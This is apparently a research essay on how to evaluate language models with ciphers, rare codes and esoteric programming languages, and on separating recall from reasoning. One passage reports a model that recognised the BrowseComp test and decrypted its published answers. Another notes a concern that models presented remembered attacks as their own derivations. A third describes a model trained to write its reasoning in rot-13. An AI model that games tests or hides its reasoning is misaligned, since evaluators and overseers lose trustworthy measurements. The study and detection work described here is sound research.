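An unsolved problem gives stronger protection against recall of the answer, because there is no answer to leak. The best-known examples are the historical ciphers that people solved with AI in autumn 2026. One was a coded letter of 1809, with two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, that gave the positions of French and allied troops. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) reports that Carter Church solved it by giving GPT-6 Astra a blurry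 scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and that the model transcribed the marks and broke the code. The coded text had therefore been in print since at least 1969. The article describes the letter as lacking a "full reading", so someone may already have read part of it.

In these cases, the model had to work for hours to find an unknown system and key, whereas most generated probes state the rule. But an unsolved cipher isn't necessarily hard. Church told the news agency AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that many such ciphers sit unattended because historians have more important problems to solve. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, said that most of the list had been solved since mid-September. This is better evidence than any single success because the list also shows which ciphers remain unsolved. Still, it isn't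 clear from news reports how many attempts failed, how much the users helped, or how much the models had learned from textbooks about similar ciphers.

The models may also have relied on programs. Begeek's *Enigma : l'IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped decipher two unsolved messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, by doing research and reproducing the machine's workings. This is impressive for models with tools, but it doesn't show that they could carry out the cipher's steps in their own written reasoning.

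Checking the answer can be difficult too. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Readers replied with a link to a claimed refutation and questioned whether the two lines of numbers were in the original 1653 book. Short messages are especially hard to check because several solutions may fit. For example, if 100 different numbers can each stand for any of 26 letters, there are 26^100 possible tables, or about 470 bits. At 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, a message needs about 147 letters to single out one solution in principle, and a two-line message may well be shorter.

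*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because a program checks every answer. It gives models the source code of 191 modern cryptographic schemes, mostly rejected candidates from competitions run by the US standards institute NIST. The model has to write a program that breaks the scheme. The benchmark then reruns that program against new secret keys, so a model can benefit from remembering a method but not a key.

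Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes, and the five main models broke between 32 and 42 of these. The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack. The models broke 14 of them at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited programming errors in the supplied code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and two exploited flaws in the design. In SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the whole 128-bit key from two queries. In KINDI, a scheme for exchanging keys, Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the published security proof. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw, so the models are very unlikely to have recalled these attacks, though they may have read about similar ones.

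For schemes with published attacks, readers can't tell from the models' written reasoning whether they remembered the method. On one such scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". The instructions forbade searching for known attacks, and Fluri and colleagues worry that models may have presented remembered attacks as their own derivations.

They therefore added AIMer, a signature scheme whose efficient attack appeared in May 2026, after the disclosed training cutoffs of all the models. The attacker sees the same secret used with a number of different public values, and fewer values make the attack harder:

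| Public values allowed | Models that succeeded, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| About 256 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 150 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

Every success used simpler algebra than the paper's main method, which works with as few as 11 values. Fluri and colleagues take the absence of that method as further evidence that no model had seen the paper. The dates are better evidence, because models in this benchmark often identified the right attack but failed to implement it. The results also vary by chance. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 values but failed with 256, although they could have ignored the extra values.

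### Publishing test items in encrypted form

Some benchmarks encrypt their published answers to keep them out of training data as readable text. This guards against accidental copying, but a capable model with internet access may be able to decrypt the answers. The clearest case involves BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, March 2026) described runs in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers using a key available in public code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reported that the model succeeded in two of 1,266 tasks and tried and failed in 16 more.

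Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in its best setup, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The case matters more for tests that hide their answers with Base64 or rot-13, because a model that can decode them doesn't need a key.

Keeping the items private works better, but other researchers then can't check them, and a company that hosts the model still receives every question. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that runs private tests inside cryptographically secure environments.

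A simpler arrangement works for generated ciphers. Before the test, the evaluator draws a long random seed that determines all the items, and publishes only its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the seed. After the test, the evaluator releases the seed and the generator so that anyone can recreate the items and confirm that nobody picked them to suit the result. Developers can then train on the generator, so the next test needs a new seed, and also a new rule if it is meant to measure more than practice.

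## Telling an unfamiliar task from a harder one

Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 96% of texts in Morse code exactly but almost none in Bacon's cipher, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*. Bacon's cipher writes each letter as a string of five A's and B's, so "Cat" becomes AAABAAAAAABAABB. The paper attributes the failure partly to how rarely the cipher appears in training data. But the cipher is also harder to read than Morse because it lacks gaps between letters, so the model has to split the text into groups of five before it can look up any of them.

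A rare code can lower a model's score because the model has had little practice with it, or because the code takes more steps, makes the input longer or requires finer control of individual characters. Unless an evaluator separates these causes, a low score caused by the code's difficulty will look like evidence that the model relies on recall.

### Longer inputs

The length of the input is the easiest of these to measure. The researchers behind the decryption benchmark encrypted the same 501 texts in nine ways and counted the tokens with a GPT-4 tokenizer. The plain texts averaged 96 tokens. For five of the ciphers, the growth in tokens and the share of texts that two models decoded exactly were:

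| Cipher | Tokens, relative to plain text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesar, shift 3 | 2.48 | 98% | 66% |
| Atbash | 2.44 | 92% | 12% |
| Vigenère | 2.41 | 1% | 1% |
| Morse | 6.90 | 96% | 81% |
| Bacon | 7.93 | 0% | 0% |

Token growth confounds comparisons between codes because each extra token is another chance for an error. Suppose a model misreads one token in 1,000, whatever the code. It would get a text of average length completely right 79% of the time in the Caesar cipher, 52% in Morse and 47% in Bacon's cipher. An evaluator could easily mistake the 32-point gap between Caesar and Bacon for an effect of familiarity, although in this example it comes entirely from the number of tokens.

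Length can't explain the whole pattern. Morse and Bacon texts are almost equally long, and Atbash texts are slightly shorter than Caesar texts, yet GPT-4o did far worse on Atbash than on Caesar. Since both of those ciphers replace one letter with another, the gap between them is good evidence that familiarity matters. The comparison between Morse and Bacon is weaker evidence because of the missing gaps. Vigenère involved an extra step. The researchers used the same general prompt for all nine methods, so a model had to identify the cipher and, for Vigenère, also find the keyword.

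The 1,536-token limit on the models' answers may also have lowered their scores. A model that listed every group of five next to its letter could easily run out of room on a text of 300 characters. But the limit can't be the main reason for the zeros, because the models failed on the short texts too.

### Five programming languages that are rare and difficult

Programming languages seem to offer a cleaner comparison, because the evaluator can set exactly the same problem in a common language and a rare one. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two integers, sorting numbers and finding the longest palindrome in a text. They asked five models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or challenges. They used the number of public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub to estimate how rare each language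 is:

| Language | What a program consists of | Repositories | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which the computer can read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Nested functions without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
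| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |

Python has from 340 to over 60,000 times as many repositories as these languages. The prompt included each language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting, some of which gave the model up to five rounds of corrections. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, got the top score of 11.2% by solving nine Befunge-98 problems after seeing the results of its earlier attempts. The models solved only problems from the easiest 20.

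Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, by contrast, adding checked solutions to the prompt raised a model's accuracy from 16.67% to 30.82% in Pyth, another rare language. Sharma and Chopra argue that the Pyth examples help a model reuse what it already knows, because Pyth derives from Python. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the two sets of languages differ in more than rarity.

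The interpretation of the results has changed since March 2026. An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* stated that high scores on standard benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The May revision drops that sentence and describes a test of performance on unfamiliar languages. It also replaces the estimate of 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data with the ratio of repositories, which is what the researchers had counted. The revised claim is easier to defend, because a model that solves 80 problems in Python and fails in Brainfuck may have reasoned well in Python.

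The main objection is that the languages are hard by design, and the revision calls their syntax "deliberately exotic". Brainfuck has no variables and no numbers longer than one byte. To add two integers, a program has to read them as characters, convert the digits, carry, and turn the result back into characters. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote such a program by hand in a later experiment, the program was 1,884 characters long and still failed. As a rough illustration, a model that gets each symbol right 99.9% of the time would write a 20-token Python program correctly 98% of the time, but a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters only 15% of the time. This gap of 83 points would appear even if the model had memorised no Python solutions.

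Sharma and Chopra answer the objection in an appendix. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and found new algorithms, so difficulty alone doesn't usually push scores into single digits. But a system can be excellent at mathematics and still lose track of memory cells in a long program. One of their examples also counts against them, because a system based on Gemini addressed 13 of 700 open problems in mathematics, less than 2%.

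They also cite good results in Rust, which is less common than Python. But Rust's designers intended it for practical use, so it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as rarity. Finally, they argue that accuracy usually declines gradually as a task gets deeper, whereas here it fell abruptly to zero after the easiest problems. The scoring rule could produce much of that drop, because a program that passes five of the six tests scores zero.

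The models' results don't simply get worse as a language's repository count falls. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, but no model solved any problems in Whitespace, while Befunge-98 had the best results. Shakespeare, the rarest language, had the third-best results. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they can't see the models' training data, and that a proper test of the cause would require training models on different amounts of an artificial language of matched complexity.

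Rare programming languages that are not meant to be difficult come closer to separating unfamiliarity from difficulty. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, used Gleam and MoonBit, two recent general-purpose languages that resemble mainstream ones. They translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models solved 59% to 89% of the problems in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Lua and Racket, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

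These models had to work from what they already knew, so the low scores may show only that they hadn't learned the syntax. Giagnorio and colleagues got better evidence by training open models further on the little Gleam and MoonBit code that exists. Scores rose to about 15%, and to more than 25% when they also transferred the ability to follow instructions from another version of the model. The problems and languages hadn't changed, so exposure must explain a good part of the gain. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) similarly tests models on a conventional language, Cangjie, to separate learning a language from solving hard problems.

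Familiarity therefore does affect programming scores, but *EsoLang-Bench* can't show how much of its gap of 89 points comes from it.

### The same problems with tools

A month after the revision, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different scores in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, the same 80 problems in each of four languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked and had three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems (99.7%), while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 36 (11.3%). The two models score similarly on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, at 78.2% and 76.8%.

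The figure for Kimi may not be for K2.5, because the paper's list of settings gives the model's identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier Moonshot model. The Kimi agent also ran in different software from the others. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 24.7%, is a safer example of a weak result.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare language instead of writing it directly, a strategy the paper calls metaprogramming. After Opus 4.6's hand-written addition program failed, the agent wrote a generator in Python, where it could name memory cells and reuse working pieces. The generator produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed every test.

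Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators. Putting their Brainfuck results for GPT-5.4 next to the earlier ones shows how much the conditions matter:

| What GPT-5.4 had | Problems solved, out of 80 | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The documentation and one attempt | 2 | Writing correct Brainfuck directly |
| Up to five rounds of corrections | 5 | Writing it and repairing it from test results |
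| A workspace and trial runs, but no generators | 29 | Longer trial and error in Brainfuck |
| The same, with generators | 79 | Building a tool in a familiar language |
| The same problems in Python, one attempt | 80 | Solving the problem itself |

Adjacent rows differ in more than one way. During the five rounds of corrections, the model saw the inputs and expected outputs of the same six tests that decided its score, while the agents learned only how many hidden tests they had passed. To enforce the ban on generators, Sharma and colleagues also removed the agent's command line. Part of the fall from 79 to 29 may come from losing the command line's other uses, such as running scripts to check output.

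Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. The idea alone helped weaker agents little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems without help, 12 with written advice to use generators, and 64 with a small library of working generator code. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53 under the same three conditions, and Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8 in all of them. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently lacked working generator code, so their problem was at least as much the task's difficulty as its unfamiliarity.

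Whitespace is the clearest example of a misleading zero score. Without tools, no model solved a single problem in it, but as agents, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each solved all 80, and even Haiku solved 65. The models without tools kept adding visible characters, such as the marks that format a block of code, even when the prompt forbade them. A script that writes the spaces and tabs avoids this problem. The zeros therefore reflected poor control over the output much more than an inability to learn the language.

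Results with tools also depend heavily on the set-up. In March, the *EsoLang-Bench* project page listed 13.8% on Brainfuck as the best result for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In June, GPT-5.4 scored 98.8% using Codex. The project page doesn't specify the model or how long the agent could work, so readers can't tell what caused the difference.

GPT-5.4's 99.7% is strong evidence that it could work out the rules of these languages well enough to write and debug programs in them, but not that it could carry out long Brainfuck computations by itself. This distinction matters even more for encoded text, because a model with a Python interpreter can decode Base64 with a single standard command. Evaluators should turn tools off to test what the model can work out by itself, and leave them on to test what a deployed agent can read.

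### Allowing or forbidding written reasoning

Written reasoning raises a similar question, and evaluators often fail to control it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad et al., 2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. In one, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

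Asking models to answer directly did not reliably stop them from writing out their reasoning. On school-level mathematics, 29 open-weight models exceeded 16 tokens in 43% of the answers that were supposed to be direct, and most of those long answers contained a reasoning step. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time.

Asking a model to answer directly, without forcing it to, can greatly distort a measurement. Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, attempted 398 competition problems with its reasoning mode off. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with when it was only asked to answer directly, but by 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. An evaluator who relied on the request would have concluded that the model hardly needed to write out its reasoning.

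Two of their other findings affect comparisons between common and rare codes. Models reasoned more on harder questions, with each 10-point increase in difficulty raising the odds of a long answer by 11%. A model that is meant to answer directly may therefore write out its steps for the rare code but not for the common one, which makes the gap between the codes look smaller than it is. However, five examples that showed only questions and answers cut the share of long answers on school mathematics from 43.7% to 4.0%. If an evaluator adds such examples only for the rare code, the model may stop writing out its steps there, which would make the gap look larger.

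In cipher tests, a 16-token limit for forcing a direct answer is usually too short to fit a decoded sentence. The evaluator knows the correct answer, so they can set the limit a few tokens above its length. Even then, the model does some of its work while it writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that producing *m* tokens takes *m* passes through the network, one after another. A model that encodes a long text in Base64 therefore gets a new pass for every token of the answer, and can work through the text block by block without writing separate reasoning.

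Short limits don't work for models that reason in a hidden phase before they answer, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* excludes them. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. With these models, an evaluator can choose the lowest reasoning setting and record how many reasoning tokens each answer used, but should not describe the result as performance without reasoning.

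Whether to allow written reasoning depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model can carry out a stated rule, the evaluator should allow it and leave plenty of room, since people also use paper for long calculations. Forbidding it gives a better idea of what the model has practised enough to do immediately. The common and rare codes are both worth testing with and without written reasoning. If the model does as well on the rare code as on the common one once it can write out its steps, it had a usable procedure and needed space to apply it. If the gap remains, the evaluator still has to find out whether the rare code is unfamiliar or harder.

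### Matching the difficulty

The most reliable way to tell an unfamiliar task from a harder one is to build a rare code out of a common one. Morse code suits this well. It uses one symbol for two letters (E and T), two symbols for four letters, three for eight and four for twelve. An evaluator can shuffle the codes among letters whose codes have the same length and print the new table in the prompt. There are 2! × 4! × 8! × 12!, or about 9 × 10^14, such tables, so the model is very unlikely to have been trained on the one it gets.

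Here is a shuffle of the two-symbol letters:

| Letter | Standard code | Shuffled code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | `.-` | `-.` |
| I | `..` | `--` |
| M | `--` | `..` |
| N | `-.` | `.-` |

With the shuffled Morse table, the word "man" changes from `-- .- -.` to `.. -. .-`. Both versions have the same number of symbols and gaps, and both take three lookups to decode. An evaluator who used Bacon's cipher instead would change the length, spacing and familiarity all at once.

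It is easy to give two cipher tasks the same number of lookups, but matching the steps in two programs is harder because a program's length can be a poor guide to the work involved in running it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) measures its test programs in several ways, including nesting depth and the length of the execution trace, a record of what happens when a program runs. One set of automatically generated programs had a median of 794 lines and another set, translated by a language model, had 106, but their median traces were almost equally long, at 190 and 180. If an evaluator can't match two tasks on both program length and trace length, reporting accuracy at several lengths of each task at least shows whether long items cause the gap in accuracy.

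Messages with the same dots and dashes in a different order may split into different numbers of tokens, so the evaluator has to match token counts here too. When the model must encode text, the rare code appears in its output, so the answers' token counts have to match as well.

An evaluator can check whether the symbols themselves cause trouble by replacing them with familiar ones. In the shuffled Morse test, the evaluator can replace each group of dots and dashes with a number from 1 to 26, in both the table and the message. A model that does well with numbers but badly with shuffled Morse can follow a table but has difficulty reading or matching the groups. GPT-4 similarly did better on the number version of the shift cipher. For Whitespace, a model could write the letters S, T and L for space, tab and line break, and a program could convert them. The language would be just as unfamiliar,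 but the model would no longer have to write invisible characters.

People who don't know Morse find both tables equally new. If they decode both versions equally well with the table in front of them, the versions are probably well matched in difficulty. If they do worse with the shuffled table, it is harder for some reason other than familiarity, as the trial with disguised languages suggested was true of strange spellings. Sharma and Chopra have no such comparison. One of them solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how difficult they are.

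The prompts for the familiar and unfamiliar versions should both print the full table, explain the gaps, specify the form of the answer and include the same number of worked examples. Otherwise the unfamiliar version tests guessing the rules as well as decoding. Test designers should also run every example through the program that scores the answers. A sample solution in *EsoLang-Bench* sets a value in the Shakespeare language with the line "You are 72." The instructions in the later study by Sharma and colleagues list that line as invalid. The first interpreter may have accepted it, but a model that learned the form from one set of instructions would fail under the other.

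Suppose a model then decodes 95% of messages in standard Morse and 60% in the shuffled version, while people do equally well on both. Most of the 35-point gap must come from the model's familiarity with standard Morse. It could lack a procedure for using a new table, or it could have one but keep reverting to the old code. As with a changed Base64 alphabet, answers that would be correct under the standard code are a sign of habit. For example, a model that reverts to standard Morse will read `.. -. .-` as "ina".

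## Finding out where the answers came from

A model that gets 70% of a test right may have worked out some of those answers, remembered others and guessed the rest. The score doesn't show how many came from each source. An evaluator can learn more by adding items that no reasoning could solve and by studying the wrong answers. For models with public weights, researchers can also examine the internal activity that leads to an answer.

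### Items that no reasoning could solve

The simplest control for a cipher test is to encode 100 sentences in rot-13, then make a second set that replaces the coded letters with random ones but keeps the spaces and punctuation. Nobody can decode the second set, so if a model still produces the original sentence for four of the items, it must have used the word lengths, the punctuation or a memory of the test. At least some of its correct answers on the first set probably have the same source. Researchers used the same logic in the earlier checks, when they removed a puzzle's examples or shuffled its translations.

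Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, developed a more informative version for tasks that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt. In one task, the model reads 20 Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative and then has to label a new one. The researchers replaced part of the vocabulary throughout the prompt, either with a fixed reversible table or with a new random word each time. Here is an invented illustration:

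| Original | Fixed table | Random each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I love this lamp | I today this lamp | I today this lamp |
| They love the colour | They today the colour | They river the colour |

With the fixed table, a model can in principle work out from the examples that "today" means what "love" usually means, but random replacements have no consistent meaning for it to work out.

Models tend to handle common words better than rare ones, so a rare replacement could lower the score by itself. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and exchanged tokens only within a group. They also chose examples that contained the words replaced in the new review, so that the model had a chance to learn the replacements.

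Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, labelled 72.3% of the Amazon reviews correctly with the fixed table and 64.7% with random replacements. The advantage of the fixed table, in percentage points, for all four models in the main experiment was:

| Task | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
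| Film reviews | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Choosing the end of a passage | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gap between the two versions is a better measure of learning from the prompt than the score is. Guessing would give 50% on the Amazon reviews, yet Llama got 64.7% when it could learn nothing about the replaced words. It must have used the unchanged words and what it already knew about reviews. The 72.3% it got with the fixed table includes the same help, so only the extra 7.6 points come from the table. The gap also grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50, as expected if the model was learning from them. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on both versions, but the gap was about the same.

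A gap can appear even if the model never deciphered the text. The examples shared replaced words with the new review, so the model could notice that "today" kept appearing in positive reviews and answer "positive" without connecting "today" with "love". Random replacement removes this shortcut too, so a model that relied on it would still show a gap. Using the shortcut counts as learning from the prompt, but it is much simpler than decoding. To test decoding, an evaluator could ask the model to write out the original review.

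Fang and colleagues looked for signs of decoding inside Llama. They used the logit lens, which treats the activity of a middle layer as if it were the last layer's and reads off the word the model would predict. As a replaced word recurred, the deeper layers began to rank the replacement above the original. Random replacements produced no such trend. They call this evidence promising but weak. Repetition may explain part of the trend, because the replacement appears many times in the prompt and the original doesn't.

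### Deleting the example that a question depends on

A smaller change is to delete one example from a puzzle and leave the rest intact. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, which had 16 examples on average. To choose the example, they defined a Question Damage Score:

*D*(*j*) = the number of questions whose text or correct answer contains a word that appears in example *j* and in no other example.

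In a puzzle on Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, the word "hoti" ("is") appears only in the third example but is needed to answer two questions. A solver who relies on the puzzle alone can't know the word without that example. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with a score above zero.

Majmudar and Filatova told three models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" when these were not enough. They then deleted the example with the highest score from each puzzle:

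| Model | Original puzzles | After the deletion | Puzzles it newly left unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 11 |

Claude also left ten more puzzles unanswered when the researchers deleted an example at random, so whether it answered had little to do with whether the deletion mattered.

The small drops don't by themselves show recall, because most questions in a damaged puzzle are still solvable. If a deletion affects two questions out of ten, the score can fall by at most 20 points, even if the model relies entirely on the examples. Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked at individual puzzles and had Gemini judge separately whether each altered puzzle was still solvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original.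 It did better on seven of these, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 70% to 90%.

The paper lists recall as one possible explanation, along with knowledge of the language and inferences that its score doesn't cover, and doesn't claim to separate these. Recall seems a poor explanation for the seven rises, because a stored answer would have helped with the original puzzle too. Each model attempted each version only once, so the rises may be due to chance. Ties are also unsurprising if the model had already got the damaged questions wrong. Accuracy on the damaged questions alone, over several runs, would be much better evidence.

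It also matters whether the missing word belongs to the question or to the answer. If the model has to translate a Pali sentence into English, it may infer "is" because the English sentence needs a verb. If it has to write the Pali, it can't work out "hoti" from the remaining examples, so a correct answer is strong evidence that it already knew the word. Languages that build long words from smaller parts are an exception. The score treats anything between two spaces as one word, so it can count a word as missing even though a solver may be able to rebuild it from parts that occur elsewhere.

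Evaluators can use the same method with a cipher that the model has to learn from examples. They would draw a random substitution table, show several coded strings with their solutions, and delete the only string that contains certain letters. Removing one letter isn't enough, because the model can work it out by elimination from the other 25. If *m* letters are missing, a guess has a 1 in *m* chance of being right. With five missing letters and random test strings, accuracy on those letters should therefore be about 20%. A clearly higher figure would mean the model was getting the information from somewhere else, perhaps a mistake in the prompt.

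### What wrong answers reveal

In rot-5, "She drank a cup of tar" becomes "Xmj iwfsp f hzu tk yfw". A model that gets the last word wrong might do so in several ways:

| Source of the error | Invented answer for "yfw" | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | tea | A likelier word than the correct one |
| One slipped step | tas | One letter is one place off |
| The wrong shift | szq | Every letter is one place off |
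| The wrong direction | dkb | Every letter is ten places off, twice the shift |

Wrong guesses make the text more probable than the correct sentence, while decoding slips usually make it less probable. For example, moving one letter of "tar" by one place gives sar, uar, tzr, tbr, taq or tas, none of which is a common English word. An evaluator can therefore use a small open model to compare the probability of the tested model's answer with that of the correct sentence. If most errors are more probable than the correct text, the tested model is probably guessing.

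To check for slips, the evaluator can measure how far each wrong letter is from the correct one. A wrong letter chosen at random would be one place off in 2 cases out of 25, or 8%. If half of the wrong letters are one place off, the model was very likely counting. A letter moved in the wrong direction ends up where a shift of 26 − *k* would put it, as happened in many of GPT-4's errors.

A missing table entry is easiest to see in Base64, where "tar" is encoded as the block dGFy. If a model has stored this block wrongly as "tap", it will decode "target" (dGFyZ2V0) as "tapget" and "guitar" (Z3VpdGFy) as "guitap". A random slip would not recur as reliably. Putting a space in front of "target" moves its letters into different blocks, so the error should disappear unless the model's entries for those blocks are also missing or wrong.

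Another check is whether the answer fits any one-to-one substitution table, which can be tested without knowing the correct answer. A model that answers "She drank a cup of tea" has read "f" as "a" in the second and third words and as "e" in the last, which no such table allows. *ALICE* (Shen and Smith, 2025) reports that large language models often break the one-to-one rule when they try to solve cryptograms, which are puzzles in an unknown substitution cipher. A model that applied a table consistently, even a wrong one, would not do this. The violation doesn't show which reading is the guess, but comparing the likelihoods of the two words often will.

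Some texts contain their own control because they have both predictable and unpredictable parts. In an example from Li and colleagues, Peter "carries a passport with the number X123456789". Context can help a model decode "carries a passport", but not the X. If a model decodes the words correctly but gets letters like the X wrong across many items, it is probably relying on context. The digits are less useful because rot-13 leaves them unchanged, and if a cipher rearranges them, a model could guess that they run from 1 to 9.

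Real errors can be hard to classify. *Base64Bench* was partly inspired by an attempt to encode a long key that got one character wrong in a stretch of 43. The paper treats this as a hint of algorithmic work but warns against drawing conclusions from one example. Guessing couldn't have produced the 42 correct characters, but the wrong one could have come from a slip in computation or a gap in a memorized table.

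Strong models pose a different problem because they make few errors. At high effort, o3-mini made ten mistakes on 625 common words. If six had been guesses, the true share of guesses among its errors could still have been anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Longer and less likely texts would produce more errors to study.

Errors are also weak evidence of how a model reached its correct answers. A model might recall common words and count through the alphabet only for rare ones. Its mistakes would then all be counting errors on rare words, and an evaluator who looked only at those mistakes would conclude that it always counted.

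### Features that respond to Base64

Researchers who study the insides of language models have known for some years that the models recognise Base64. In 2023 a team at Anthropic split the activity of a small one-layer model into "features", patterns that respond to particular kinds of input. One of the researchers, thebasepoint (2023), writes that a coarse split gave one feature that was active on all Base64 text and made the model predict short random-looking tokens such as "zc" and "ZY".

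A finer split, into about 4,000 features, gave three features for Base64. One responded to single digits and another to everything except single digits. These two features differed because of the tokenizer. If a 7 is a token by itself, the next token can't be 8, because the tokenizer would have joined them into 78. The model had learned this regularity, which has nothing to do with what the text means.

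The third feature seemed to respond at random until one of the team noticed that it was especially active on ICAg, which is three spaces in Base64. He decoded the other strings that activated it, and every one turned into readable text, usually program code. So even this tiny model distinguished Base64-encoded plain text from other Base64 data.

A model can learn to recognize the Base64 form of plain English text without recovering any letters, and this is easy to mistake for decoding. The character codes for ordinary letters, digits and punctuation all lie between 32 and 126, so the first character of every four-character Base64 block must be a capital letter from I to Z or a small letter from a to f, whereas blocks of random data can begin with any of the 64 characters. For example, the encoded form of "Cat" begins with Q, "dog" with Z and three spaces with I. A model could also have learned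 that strings such as ICAg are common in encoded source code, where lines often start with spaces.

Newer models have similar features. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of them, lists one in Google's Gemma 3 27B with the automatically generated label "base64 and hex strings". The label describes what activates the feature, so this is again evidence of recognition. A model that isn't told which encoding was used must recognise it first, but needs much more than recognition to decode the text.

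Probes have also shown that models represent the letters of some texts better than others. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to read a particular value from a model's internal activity. *SubTokenTest* (2026) used probes on Qwen2.5-7B and recovered the most information about characters from normal words, less from misspelled words, and the least from random letters. A model may therefore do worse on random strings partly because it represents their letters less well, even if it applies the cipher equally well to random strings and normal words. Evaluators who use random strings to rule out guessing could check for this by asking the model to copy or spell out the same strings.

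### Studies of models that use ciphers

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in rot-13 and its answers in English. They asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where a famous person was born. With the logit lens, they could often read the English word the model was about to write in rot-13. This worked best in the middle-to-late layers, particularly around layer 58.

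The result suggests that the model chose an English word first and then converted it to rot-13. It doesn't show how the conversion worked, since the model could have shifted each letter or looked up whole pieces of words. Fang and Marks also point out that their light training on translated text may have preserved the original model's English representations. A model that learned to use a code in some other way might have quite different internal representations. The study is about writing in code, so it doesn't show how a model reads it.

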